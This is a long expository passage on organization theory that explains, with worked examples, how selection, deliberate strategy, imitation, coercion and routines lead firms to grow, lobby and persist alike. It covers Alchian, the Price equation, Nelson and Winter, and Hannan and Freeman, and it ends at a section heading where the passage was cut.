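# Selection versus deliberate strategy: why organizations come to grow, lobby and persist alike

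## Five ways organizations come to behave alike

In the study of organizations, convergence means that different organizations come to behave the same way. Business firms are the standard case. They differ in their products, owners and founders' goals, yet many reinvest profit in expansion, and most try to stay in existence, often long after their first product has gone. Large firms in otherwise dissimilar industries also hire lobbyists to influence laws and regulations. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, by Boxenbaum and Jonsson, describes what makes organizations more or less similar as a longstanding question in organization research.

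Firms are less alike in lobbying than in growth and survival. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra) followed American firms from 1998 to 2006 and found that few lobbied, that larger firms were more likely to lobby, and that firms seldom started or stopped from one year to the next. The question about lobbying is therefore why large firms do it and keep doing it. Growth and survival will be common among existing firms whatever the cause, because every firm open today has survived so far and nearly every large firm was once smaller.

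Five processes could make organizations behave alike. The most familiar is planning, or deliberate strategy, in which someone in the organization chooses a behavior because they expect it to serve a goal. For example, a chief executive might read a draft tariff bill, work out what it would cost the company and hire a lobbyist.

Selection changes a population of firms because some survive or grow more than others, even if no firm changes itself. If lobbying wins the contracts and exemptions that keep a firm solvent, lobbying becomes more common as firms that don't lobby close. The economist Armen Alchian gave an early statement of this view of selection in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950).

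A firm imitates when it takes up a behavior because other firms show it. It is coerced when somebody with power over it, such as a government, a parent company or a dominant customer, requires the behavior. Few firms are ordered to lobby, but a supplier comes close to this if it must join a trade association to keep its main customer and its dues pay the association's lobbyists. The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields*, a reprint of their 1983 article, name both processes and add a normative one, which works through the professions. Professional norms spread partly by example and partly by sanction, so they can be divided between imitation and coercion.

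Finally, organizations can come to behave alike by chance, even when nothing about the behavior makes this likely. Suppose three of the ten firms in an industry lobby, and six of the ten close at random. One time in thirty, all three lobbying firms will be among the four that remain, and the share of firms that lobby will have risen from three in ten to three in four.

Planning and imitation can overlap, because a manager who copies a prospering rival presumably expects to gain from it. A workable test is whether the firm would have adopted the behavior without seeing another firm do it, though outsiders will seldom know the answer.

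### One industry, two histories

Suppose an industry has 100 firms, 30 of which lobby. Ten years later, 40 firms remain and 28 of them lobby, so the share that lobbies has risen from 30% to 70%. These counts show that the industry has converged on lobbying, but not how it happened.

One possibility is that the firms come to behave alike because of which ones close. Over the decade, 28 of the 30 lobbying firms survive, but only 12 of the 70 others do. None of them changes its behavior, so lobbying becomes more common without any surviving firm having to decide to start.

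In the conversion history, lobbying makes no difference to survival. Of the 30 lobbying firms, 12 last the decade, as do 28 of the 70 others, which is 40% of each group. Then 16 of those 28 take up lobbying, so the industry again has 28 lobbying firms out of 40.

The two final snapshots are identical, including the 12 firms that do not lobby, so only a record that follows each firm by name from start to finish can distinguish the two histories. The difference matters to anyone who wanted a different outcome. In the conversion history, 16 managements decided to start lobbying, and somebody might have talked them out of it. In the closure history, no management made such a decision, and lobbying would have spread less only if other firms had closed.

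### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who later turned to evolutionary theory, published in 1970 an equation that divides any such change into two parts. Economists have since used it to model the evolution of firms, according to *The generalized Price equation* (2020). In words:

change in the average = selection part + part due to change within survivors

In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) / w̄ + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ) / w̄

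The trait zᵢ is 1 if firm i lobbies at the start and 0 if it does not, so its average z̄ is the share of firms that lobby. The outcome wᵢ is 1 if the firm survived and 0 if it closed, and its average w̄ is 0.4 in both histories. The change in the firm's own trait, Δzᵢ, is 1 for a firm that took up lobbying. E is the average over all 100 original firms. The covariance, Cov, is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages. It is positive when firms with the trait survive more often than firms without it, and zero when both survive equally often.

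Only survivors count toward the closing average, so it equals E[w(z + Δz)] / w̄. Subtracting the opening average z̄ gives the change in the average, which has two parts. The first, E(wz)/w̄ − z̄, equals Cov(w, z)/w̄, and the second is E(wΔz)/w̄.

In the closure history, 28 of the 100 firms both lobbied and survived, so E(wz) is 0.28. The product of the averages is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The covariance is therefore 0.16, and dividing by 0.4 gives 0.40. No firm changed, so the within-firm part is zero and the whole rise of 40 percentage points is selection. In the conversion history, E(wz) is 0.12, the same as the product of the averages, so the selection part is zero. The 16 converts give E(wΔz) = 0.16, and dividing by 0.4 again gives 0.40, which means the whole rise is change within firms.

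Nothing confines an industry to these extremes. All the histories below run from 30% to 70%, with the two parts in percentage points.

| History | Lobbying firms that survive (of 30) | Other firms that survive (of 70) | Survivors that take up lobbying | Selection part | Change within firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 28 | 12 | 0 | +40 | 0 |
| Conversion | 12 | 28 | 16 | 0 | +40 |
| Mixed | 20 | 20 | 8 | +20 | +20 |
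| Contrary | 6 | 34 | 22 | −15 | +55 |

In the contrary history, lobbying firms fail more often than the rest, perhaps because of the expense, but lobbying spreads anyway because so many survivors take it up. The behavioral scientist Daniel Nettle produced the same effect in a simulation of singers, described in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020). The simulation ran for 20 generations of 1,000 singers, and each new singer learned from five older ones. In one version, singers of simple songs attracted more learners, which is selection. In another, learners picked teachers at random but tended to simplify what they had heard. In the last, selection favored complexity because singers of complex songs attracted more learners, but the learners forgot enough to reverse its effect. Songs became steadily simpler in all three versions, at almost the same rate.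 Nettle concludes that a steady trend in human culture does not prove selection. Inferring selection from a trend is safer in genetics, because copying DNA does not systematically favor one direction, whereas people have biases, poor memories and deliberate strategies.

The equation also covers growth. In *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis*, the economist Esben Sloth Andersen sets w at one plus a firm's growth rate and weights each firm by its share of the industry. If all 100 firms start at equal size, none close, and the 30 lobbying firms grow to almost five and a half times their size while the others don't grow, lobbying firms end up making up 70% of the industry. The rise is again entirely due to selection.

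### What selection requires

Selection needs variation, because closures cannot change the share of firms that lobby if every firm lobbies or none does. It also needs a link between the trait and survival or growth. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, shows how the covariance combines these two conditions. It equals the variance of the trait times the slope of a straight line fitted to survival against the trait. In the closure history, the slope is the difference between the two survival rates, 93% minus 17%, or about 0.76. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the product is the 0.16 found above. As a trait becomes nearly universal, its variance shrinks and selection can change its share less. If 95% of firms in an industry already lobby, the share can rise by at most five percentage points.

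The remaining condition is retention, which means that firms must keep the trait long enough for its effect on survival to show in the population. If the same closures occur but each surviving firm then decides afresh whether to lobby, with the old 30% odds, on average 12 of the 40 will lobby and the share will return to where it began. Selection still contributes +40 points, but change within firms contributes −40. The persistence that Kerr and colleagues found suggests that lobbying meets this condition, at least among American firms in those years.

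Organisms retain traits through their genes. For firms, Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. This makes imitation part of selection, because it passes on successful practices. Andersen instead puts imitation in the part of the equation separate from selection, together with innovation, learning and random drift. Andersen's placement is more useful for telling the five processes apart, since a firm that copies another has changed itself.

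Gardner's derivation traces every member of the later population to exactly one member of the earlier one. In real industries, a start-up has no such ancestor and a merged company has two, so anyone applying the equation has to decide how to count them, and that decision will affect the result.

### What the equation leaves open

The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any change. Critics have compared it to the footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing but defends it as a definition of selection, which is useful to someone who does not yet know what the term covers. It cannot predict the next decade of the 100-firm industry. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) concedes that the equation's abstract form holds too little information to follow selection through several rounds.

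This form of the equation also does not identify causes. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), which applies the equation to firms and their departments, prefers this form because it uses only covariances and assumes nothing about causes. Suppose that 40 of the 100 firms were large, that 28 of the 30 lobbying firms were among them, and that the large firms survived because they were large. If all 40 large firms survive and all 60 small firms close, the figures are exactly those of the closure history, even though lobbying had no effect on survival and was only correlated with size. This could also be true of real firms, since lobbying and size are closely linked in the American data.

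Luck can also look like selection. In the ten-firm industry where closures were decided by lot, chance alone produces a selection part of 45 points. Gardner proposes replacing each firm's actual fate with its expected one, averaged over everything that might have happened, but nobody can observe a firm's expected fate. Luck is easier to rule out when there are many firms. If the 60 closures among the 100 firms had been decided by lot, about 12 lobbying firms would have survived, give or take two or three, and 28 survivors would be practically impossible.

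The part due to change within survivors is harder still to interpret, because it includes everything that is not selection. Andersen calls it the innovation effect and Gardner calls it transmission. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022), a study of online communities, calls it "stochastic forces", which makes it sound like noise. In the conversion history it consists of 16 firms that took up lobbying. They may have calculated that lobbying would be profitable, copied the 12 firms that already did it, obeyed a parent company, or each hired a new chief executive who happened to have political contacts. Any mixture of these explanations gives the same 40 points. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as who adopted first, what managers wrote to one another at the time, and whether a firm stops when lobbying is no longer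 profitable.

A large selection part doesn't rule out planning either. In the closure history, 30 firms were already lobbying when the decade opened, and the equation doesn't explain how they came to do so. Each may have had an excellent plan, in which case lobbying would have begun through planning and spread through selection. Alchian was interested in blind survival, but he wrote that individual motivation and foresight, "while sufficient, are not necessary", and denied that he was arguing they were absent.

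Selection can also be deliberate. Andersen points out that the equation can be applied again within each firm, to its plants or divisions, and that selection at some of these levels is conscious. For example, if a conglomerate owns ten subsidiaries, three of which lobby, and sells six of the seven that do not, the share that lobby rises from 30% to 75%. The rise is due to selection alone, even though head office planned every sale.

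## The case for selection: competition keeps the firms that happen to fit

Alchian's argument grew out of a dispute over whether businessmen do the calculations that economics textbooks ascribe to them, choosing how many workers to hire and how much to produce to maximize profit. In 1946 the economist Richard Lester argued that they do not, so the theory must be wrong, and Fritz Machlup answered that they do, so it must be right. Alchian later called both positions irrelevant, as Levallois (2008) recounts in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*. He thought the theory's predictions could come true even if no businessman did the calculations, because firms that chose badly would close.

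### Why "maximize profit" does not pick out an action

The argument starts from uncertainty. A manager can foresee only a range of possible results for each action, and the ranges for different actions overlap. Suppose a toolmaker can keep its present product, which will earn between $50,000 and $110,000 a year, or build a new factory, which might lose $200,000 or earn $440,000. If all results within each range are equally likely, the factory has the higher average, $120,000 against $80,000, but it could ruin the firm. The instruction to maximize profit does not tell the owner which to choose, even though somebody may be able to say afterwards which would have earned more.

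Alchian objected that choosing the higher average ignores the spread of possible results, which is what made the owner's choice difficult. Two sensible owners may prefer different ranges. The rule also requires decent estimates of the odds, and Alchian had seen how poor estimates could be. While working for the RAND Corporation, a research organization financed mainly by the US Air Force, he tested the formulas that contractors used to predict the labor needed to build airplanes. For a run of 1,000 planes, the formulas were off by 25% on average.

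### How an environment can "adopt" firms

Managers may be unable to identify the best action, but some firms still make money and others lose it. Alchian argues that firms survive if they actually make a profit, however they came by it. That profit need not be the largest possible. A firm only needs to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf.

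Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict that soon only that road will have traffic. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will move too, even though no traveller has changed course. In Alchian's phrase, the environment has "adopted" the remaining drivers, though an observer might credit them with foresight or think they had adapted to the conditions. The prediction does require that some travellers took the right road.

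Edith Penrose, later known for her theory of how firms grow, criticized this argument in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). One of her objections, which Garcia Gojon (2023) summarizes in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*, was that an economist who knows which firms will survive must also know how to make a profit, and businessmen could then learn it too. Alchian answered in 1953 that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a particular case. His answer seems right for the predictions he mostly had in mind, which concern the direction of a change. An economist can expect higher wages to favor firms that use less labor, even without knowing how any one firm should run its plant.

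In Alchian's own example, wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he will not adjust his workforce. Half of the 100 firms in the industry employ ten workers per machine and the other half employ six, so the average is eight. Higher wages hurt the first group more, and 20 of its firms close, compared with five of the others. The remaining 75 firms employ 7.6 workers per machine on average. The industry now uses fewer workers per machine, as the textbook predicts, although the surviving firms did not adjust their workforces, just as the businessmen had said. In the Price equation, the selection term accounts for the whole change.

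This is why Alchian thought that questionnaires could not settle the dispute between Lester and Machlup. The example shows that survey answers can't refute the textbook theory, but it does not show that the theory is correct. To find that out, someone would have to record which firms closed.

### Imitation, purpose and the biological analogy

Alchian began with random choice to isolate the effect of the environment, though he did not believe that businessmen choose as blindly as his travellers. He then added two kinds of purposeful behavior. The first is imitation. Managers who cannot tell which action is best copy what successful firms have in common. Alchian explained conventional markups, standard accounting ratios and "proper" advertising policy in this way. Copying also protects managers, because people forgive a failed convention more easily than a failed innovation. Some inaccurate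 copies turn out better than the original, so firms can innovate by accident.

He had less confidence in the second kind, trial and error. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but it may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. A firm that makes only small improvements can get stuck in the same way. Changing conditions also make trials hard to judge. A company that cuts its prices and loses money in a recession cannot easily tell whether the price cut was a mistake. Alchian concluded that success emerges because many firms try different things, not because each firm gradually finds the best course.

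Adding purpose makes the argument more realistic but leaves it less clear what selection explains. Lagueux (1998), in *Rationalité et sélection naturelle en économie*, distinguishes arguments that rely on natural selection in the strict sense from arguments that depend on a hidden assumption of purpose. The wage example is selection in the strict sense, but if managers bought machines because rivals with more of them were prospering, the change would occur within firms.

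Penrose thought that purpose belonged at the center of the theory. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she held that an analogy can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that comparisons with biology leave out the businessman's deliberate search for profit. She also thought that they gave the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and drew attention away from public policy. As an example, she cited a remark attributed to John D. Rockefeller that compared the growth of a large business to producing a splendid rose by sacrificing the early buds around it. A contributor to Liberty Matters (2017), an online forum, wrote that an entrepreneur must discover a profitable opportunity before competition can favor it.

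Alchian replied that his theory did not depend on the analogy, which he had included because readers of an earlier draft found it helpful. Penrose answered by quoting his article, which said that the approach "embodies the principles of biological evolution and natural selection". Alchian's position is logically stronger, because the travellers and the wage example work without any biology. His theory also does not imply that surviving firms deserve to survive, since a firm that lives on subsidies passes his test as well as one that makes a better product. Entrepreneurs can discover opportunities by accident, although it is doubtful that most do.

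The analogy does point to a gap, however, because selection works only if firms retain their traits, and Alchian did not make clear what keeps a firm behaving as it did before. Levallois notes in the 2008 article that Penrose and later critics thought this a serious weakness.

### From beating rivals to maximizing profit

Alchian claimed that survivors do better than their actual rivals. In 1951 Stephen Enke, the colleague who had urged him to write up the argument, went further, claiming that in an actively competitive industry only firms that have "almost or completely" optimized will survive in the long run, whether through luck or skill (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). If so, economists could make predictions about the industry as if every firm knew how to maximize its profit.

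An example shows how the two claims differ. Suppose the best way to make a chair costs $10 and a slightly worse way costs $11. At a price of $12, firms using either method survive. If enough $10 firms enter or expand, the price falls toward $10 and the others fail, as Enke expected. But if nobody has discovered the $10 method, the $11 firms are the best available and can survive indefinitely.

Milton Friedman, who had refereed Alchian's article, gave the stronger claim its best-known form in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). An expert billiard player makes shots as if he had solved the equations for the path of the ball. Similarly, Friedman argued, firms behave as if they were maximizing their expected returns. A firm may act from habit or by chance, but if its behavior happens to match what a maximizer would do, it will prosper and gain the resources to expand. Otherwise it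 will lose resources and last only as long as someone outside supplies more. Friedman concluded that natural selection "helps to validate" the assumption that firms maximize.

Alchian had already resisted this step in 1950, writing that anyone who equates positive profits with maximum profits by assuming perfect competition hides an important difference behind "a very implausible assumption". The difference affects what we can infer from a firm's survival. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, argue that when successful firms keep practices that look wasteful, such as redundant steps in making decisions, this is evidence that the practices are efficient. They present this as an implication of Alchian's theory, but it fits Friedman's better. For Alchian, survival depends on a firm's whole position relative to its rivals, so a firm with an excellent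 product could keep a wasteful habit for decades. *A Tale of Two Classics* compares Friedman's reasoning to assuming that a trait is an adaptation without testing other explanations, a mistake the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized.

In a 1953 rejoinder, Penrose asked where the competition comes from. The stronger claim requires firms to keep entering and expanding until the price falls to the lowest possible cost. Presumably they do this because they want profits, so an argument that was supposed to work without motives seems to need them. Alchian's weaker claim requires only that firms with continuing losses eventually close, but it also implies less. In Garcia Gojon's example, two firms choose at random and repeat their choices if they at least break even, and both end up with maximum profit only 16% of the time.

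The economist Tjalling Koopmans raised another objection in 1957. As Blume and Easley summarize it, economists who defend the assumption of profit maximization by appealing to selection should model the selection process. A model would have to specify how quickly losses close a firm, who replaces it, and how prices change as some firms grow and others disappear. It might show that the assumption holds only under some conditions.

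Friedman generally held that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions, which would make a model of selection optional. But selection was also one of his reasons for trusting the assumption that firms maximize profit, and the claim that selection favors such firms could be false. Alchian was closer to Koopmans than to Friedman here. He ended his article by saying that the formal version of his approach would have to wait until economists used the mathematics of random processes. Economists have since built models of selection, and in some of them it does not favor firms that maximize profit.

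### Order from a limited budget

Gary Becker's *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) showed that markets can respond in an orderly way even if people choose at random and nobody goes out of business. Suppose many shoppers each have $100 to divide between bread and other goods, and a unit of either costs $1. If they divide their money at random, with every division equally likely, they buy 50 loaves each on average. Now let the price of bread double. Even if each shopper receives an extra $50, which is enough to afford the old average purchase, the most bread anyone can buy is 75 loaves, and the average falls to 37.5. Shoppers buy less bread on average, as in the textbook account, because what they can afford has changed.

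Becker applied similar reasoning to firms, which cannot lose money forever, whatever they intend. If a firm divides a fixed budget for labor and machines at random, it will on average hire fewer workers when wages rise. This would count as change within firms, and it requires neither planning nor imitation. A budget limit can explain why firms buy less lobbying when lobbyists raise their fees, but not why firms want to lobby at all.

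### Growth and lobbying if the view is right

Alchian held that how common a behavior is depends on how likely firms are to try it and how likely they are to survive if they do. Firms can therefore grow without ambitious managers. Some happen to have low costs or popular products, and their profits pay for expansion. If selection is the main cause of growth, growth should follow profits more closely than it follows what owners say they want.

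Selection removes firms for not growing only where size itself helps firms compete or survive. A bakery that makes a profit every year and pays all of it to its owners passes Alchian's test indefinitely. It is in danger only if expansion gives its rivals an advantage, for example if large ovens let them bake more cheaply and cut their prices.

For lobbying, the view predicts that firms that lobby will close less often, or grow faster, than otherwise similar firms that do not. If governments stopped rewarding lobbying, it would become rarer even if no firm decided to give it up, because the firms paying for it would fall behind. This would be true even if executives said they lobbied out of civic duty. Enke and Friedman's version also implies that surviving firms would behave as if they spent on lobbying until the last dollar brought back exactly a dollar. In Alchian's version, a firm with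 a comfortable lead over its rivals could waste money on lobbyists for years.

Whether selection favors lobbying should also depend on what a firm lobbies for, since survival depends on its position relative to rivals. Suppose one steelmaker pays for a campaign that wins a tariff on foreign steel. Every domestic steelmaker benefits, but the others avoid the cost of the campaign. Competition among them would work against lobbying, although a tariff that saved the whole industry would save its lobbying firms as well. A contract or exemption for a single firm gives that firm an advantage over the others, so selection should favor lobbying for private benefits more strongly.

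Penrose also objected that firms deliberately change their environment, and this objection is strongest for lobbying. *The Penrosian Legacy, the Theory of Innovative Enterprise, and Business History* similarly describes her later theory as one in which a firm grows by transforming the technology and market conditions that standard theory treats as fixed. Alchian's economist can predict the traffic out of Chicago because the travellers cannot move the gasoline stations, but a firm that gets a law changed has altered the conditions it operates under. Alchian could reply that changing the law is another action that firms try and that is sometimes profitable. But to predict which firms will survive, the economist would then have to predict which laws they will manage to change, which depends partly on their plans.

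## The case for routines: firms follow rules and competition sorts the rules

Selection can change an industry only if firms keep their habits long enough for competition to act on them, and Alchian left open why they would. The best-known answer is Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). *An Evolutionary Theory* describes firms as running on routines, regular ways of doing things that people follow without making a new decision each time. Because routines last and differ between firms, competition can favor some over others. Nelson and Winter drew on work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon University), where researchers in the 1950s had observed how companies made decisions.

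### Good enough instead of best

Herbert Simon, a leading member of the Carnegie group, had begun by studying Milwaukee's public recreation program in the mid-1930s. The school board and the public works department ran the program together. Their heads seemed to agree about its aims but argued constantly over how to divide the money between maintaining playgrounds and supervising play. According to the textbooks, they should have shifted money until the last dollar did equal good in both uses. Simon (1978) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that they couldn't, because nobody could measure what a dollar achieved in either. One manager thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the other as a place where children played under adult guidance.

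Simon called the general condition bounded rationality. People try to choose sensibly, but they don't know all their options, can't work out all the consequences and often have no common scale for comparing results. One way to cope is satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a target instead of searching for the best. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives the example of a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. If offers arrive one at a time, the seller can take the first that reaches $15,000 without estimating what later buyers might pay.

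The same approach greatly reduces the search in chess. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow about a septillion (10^24) legal sequences. By looking for a clearly winning position and checking only moves that might lead there, he cut this to fewer than 100 sequences in each of the two positions he tried.

Targets also change with experience. Good offers raise the price a seller considers acceptable, and a run of poor ones lowers it. Simon granted that in the long run this adjustment might lead to the best choice, allowing for the cost of searching, but the seller would reach that choice without calculating it.

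Richard Cyert and James March applied these ideas to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm—40 Years and Counting* calls one of the most influential management books of all time. They treated the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. Simon had already argued that an organization survives as long as each group gets enough to stay, and that the groups may bargain over whatever is left. Cyert and March argued that this bargaining usually produces separate targets for sales, inventory, profit and so on rather than one overall goal, and that managers attend to whichever target they are missing. Managers look for a remedy close to the problem and stop when they find one that is good enough. If sales fall, they look at prices and advertising before they ask whether the company should be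 in that business.

Between shortfalls, the firm runs on standard operating procedures. In a department store that Cyert and March studied, the rule for pricing ordinary goods was to divide the cost by 0.6 and round to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $12 was priced at $19.95. Their computer program, which followed the store's rules, predicted about 95% of these prices to the cent. A textbook firm would have estimated how many customers each possible price would attract.

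Following rules can be good management. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, points out that the profit motive is probably strongest among top executives, who have more important things to do than set individual prices. They may do better to leave daily operations on "automatic pilot".

### The model, step by step

While the Carnegie group was studying firms, Winter was testing Friedman's claim that selection makes firms behave like maximizers. In his Yale dissertation, finished in 1964, he found that the answer depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. However, he had chosen his firms' rules mainly for mathematical convenience. Cyert and March described realistic firms but did not model how competition would affect them. Winter reviewed their book and wondered what would happen if he put firms like theirs into a model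 of a market. He and Nelson had been colleagues at RAND from 1959 to 1961 and worked there together again later in the 1960s. Their own book grew out of conversations there between 1966 and 1968.

In simplified form, their model works as follows:

1. Each firm has a routine, which fixes its cost per unit, and a stock of capital, which fixes how much it can make.
2. All firms produce at capacity. Total output determines the price, and each firm's profit follows from the price and its costs.
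3. A firm that earns a satisfactory return on its capital keeps its routine.
4. A firm that earns less searches. It tries a variation on its own routine or copies another firm, and it switches only if the new routine is more profitable at current prices. Chance affects what it finds.
5. Profitable firms buy more capital and firms with losses sell some. The next round then begins at step 2.

In this invented example, three paint makers each start with $10,000 of equipment, and it takes $10 of equipment to make one can a year. The industry can sell 3,000 cans at $10 each, and the price falls by 20 cents for every 100 cans beyond that. The firms reinvest all their profit and are satisfied with a 10% return.

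| Round and price | Firm | Capital at start | Cost per can | Return | Capital at end | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, $10.00 | A | $10,000 | $8.00 | 20% | $12,000 | None |
| 1, $10.00 | B | $10,000 | $9.00 | 10% | $11,000 | None |
| 1, $10.00 | C | $10,000 | $10.50 | −5% | $9,500 | Adjusts its own method, cost falls to $9.50 |
| 2, $9.50 | A | $12,000 | $8.00 | 15% | $13,800 | None |
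| 2, $9.50 | B | $11,000 | $9.00 | 5% | $11,550 | Copies A imperfectly, cost falls to $8.50 |
| 2, $9.50 | C | $9,500 | $9.50 | 0% | $9,500 | Finds nothing better |

Firm B's costs are the same in both rounds. It starts to search in the second round only because the industry's expansion lowered the price and took B below its target.

The Price equation splits the improvement into selection and changes within firms. With firms weighted by capital, the industry's average cost falls by about 59 cents a can over the two rounds. Selection accounts for 15 cents, because A grew fastest while C shrank, and the new methods at B and C account for the other 44. Most of the gain in this example therefore comes from firms changing what they do, even though economists call the theory evolutionary. Winter and Nelson accordingly combined Darwin's view of evolution with Lamarck's, in which parents can pass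 on traits they acquired during their lives. Their later survey, *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics* (2002), describes routines as the product of both learning and selection.

### Why the survivors may not be maximizers

In Friedman's account, the surviving firms behave as if they had calculated the most profitable course. In this model they may never come close to it. Suppose there is a way to make paint for $6 a can, but it looks nothing like the methods of A, B or C. As with the $10 way to make a chair, competition cannot favor a method that nobody has found. C's small adjustments won't reach it, and A isn't searching because it is content with a 15% return. A would start to search only in the fourth round, when the price has fallen to about $8.71 and its return to about 7%. Competition therefore improves the industry partly by lowering returns until satisfied firms start to search.

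The most profitable routine can change as prices change. Suppose A's $8 pays for a quarter of an hour of labor at $20 an hour and $3 of materials, while B's original $9 pays for a tenth of an hour and $7 of materials. If the wage rises to $30, A's cost becomes $10.50 and B's becomes $10, so B now has the better routine, even if A prospered under the old wage. A's own expansion might cause this by bidding up wages. Blume and Easley quote Winter and Nelson's warning that the ranking of decision rules by profit "may not be invariant with respect to market conditions".

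The model assumes that firms invest their profits, so it does not explain why they want to grow. But reinvestment is also a rule, and competition can select for it. If A had paid all its profit to its owners, it would have finished the second round with $10,000 of equipment instead of $13,800. Over time, firms that reinvest will own most of an industry's capital, even if the firms that pay out their profits never close.

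The theory suggests that firms start lobbying when they are in trouble. A firm that misses its profit target looks for a remedy close to what it already knows, so a company that deals with regulators every week should think of lobbying sooner than one that has never met them. Once it has lobbyists, habit may lead it to keep them. A firm that planned everything would hire lobbyists whenever it expected them to bring in more than they cost, in good years as well as bad.

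### Do shortfalls make firms search?

Many studies have tested whether firms respond to missed targets. Researchers typically compare a firm's results with its own past results or with those of similar firms, then look at whether firms that fall short innovate, change or take risks more than others. *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship* combines 259 results from 154 such studies, published over three decades. Most of these studies start from the prediction that poor results make a firm more likely to respond than good results do. The findings vary widely, and the evidence is stronger for search than for actual change. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021), a review of 113 studies, also set out to explain this variation.

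The weaker evidence for change is not a serious problem for the model, because a firm can search and find nothing worth adopting, as C did in the second round. But it makes the theory less useful for predicting what a particular firm will do after a bad year. The studies also don't show how managers decide. A manager who calculated that research would pay better after a bad year than after a good one could produce the same data.

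There is more direct evidence that people search close to what they know. In 1958, Simon and DeWitt Dearborn reported what executives who had all read the same business school case saw as the company's main problem. Sales and accounting executives mostly identified a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization. A company's remedy may therefore depend on which department it asks.

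### Can a routine do the work of a gene?

Critics doubt that routines are comparable to genes, which copy accurately and can last for many generations. In 2005 the management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss objected to treating routines as things that belong to an organization. As Winter describes their argument, explanations in social science should start from individuals, and a theory built on routines neglects the people who carry them out. Foss (2006), in *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?*, attributes the 1982 book's limited influence on economics to the chapters that develop these ideas.

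For sorting alone, the answer to Foss's question seems to be no. In the paint example, the reason A's cost stayed at $8 made no difference. A patent, a long lease or a stubborn founder would have had the same effect as a routine, provided A's difference from its rivals lasted long enough for A to outgrow them. The theory needs routines to explain why such differences last when no patent or lease protects them.

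Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan tested this in the laboratory in 1994 by having pairs of people play a card game repeatedly. The pairs became faster and settled into fixed sequences of moves, which they sometimes used even when a better sequence was available. Cohen and Bacdayan concluded that people store routines in procedural memory, which holds skills such as riding a bicycle. Winter finds the experiment compelling. It also partly answers Felin and Foss, because it explains a routine through the people who perform it, although a pair of card players is very different from a corporation.

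Copying a routine from one organization to another is hard. People can't fully explain many of their skills, and staff often depart from the written procedure, so a rival can't reproduce a routine from the manual alone. Gabriel Szulanski and Robert Jensen found in 2006 that a franchise network expanding abroad stalled when it adapted the business from the start, and grew rapidly when it kept close to the original. This suggests that businesses can copy routines across sites, but only with effort.

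Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) defend the comparison with biology by distinguishing what gets copied from what competes. Habits and routines are replicators, like genes. The firm is an interactor, which succeeds or fails as a whole, and its routines succeed or fail with it. On this view, a routine can spread without being useful. If a firm with cheap production also has a pointless lobbying office, the cheap production makes the firm grow, and the lobbying office may grow with it.

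The remaining objection is that managers design the routines. Winter agrees that they design many of them, but adds that people come to perform frequent, consistent tasks automatically, however the tasks began. So when employees follow a rule without thinking, we learn little about whether somebody once thought hard about it. Daniel Levinthal, another management scholar, has compared executives to Gregor Mendel, who chose which pea plants to cross but could not control how the offspring turned out. Executives decide what to try and which trials to continue, but do not control how well the results sell. The better they can predict sales, the less of the outcome competition between firms explains.

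## Structural inertia against strategic choice: are organizations replaced or redirected?

Nelson and Winter's firms look for something better when profits fall short, and some find it. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman doubted that existing organizations change very much. *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (Hannan and Freeman 2013, first published in 1977) proposed studying how competition and selection change whole populations of organizations, as an alternative to the dominant view that managers observe the environment and adapt their organizations to it.

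Hannan and Freeman asked why there are so many kinds of organization, and their answer also explains why organizations behave alike. Organizations that face the same conditions grow alike because the ones that fit badly disappear, and there are many kinds because conditions vary from place to place. When a supermarket opens near a row of grocers, the grocers usually close rather than turn into supermarkets, and a delicatessen may open in one of the empty shops.

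Hannan and Freeman gave several reasons why managers can't simply adapt their organizations. A firm has sunk money into equipment and specialists that it cannot easily use for anything else, and its executives see only part of what is happening. Reorganizing takes money and authority away from some departments, which resist and can cite precedent. Licenses and laws may also keep the firm out of a new line of business. An organization that abandons its original purpose may lose the people who supported it for that purpose.

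### Why selection might favor organizations that resist change

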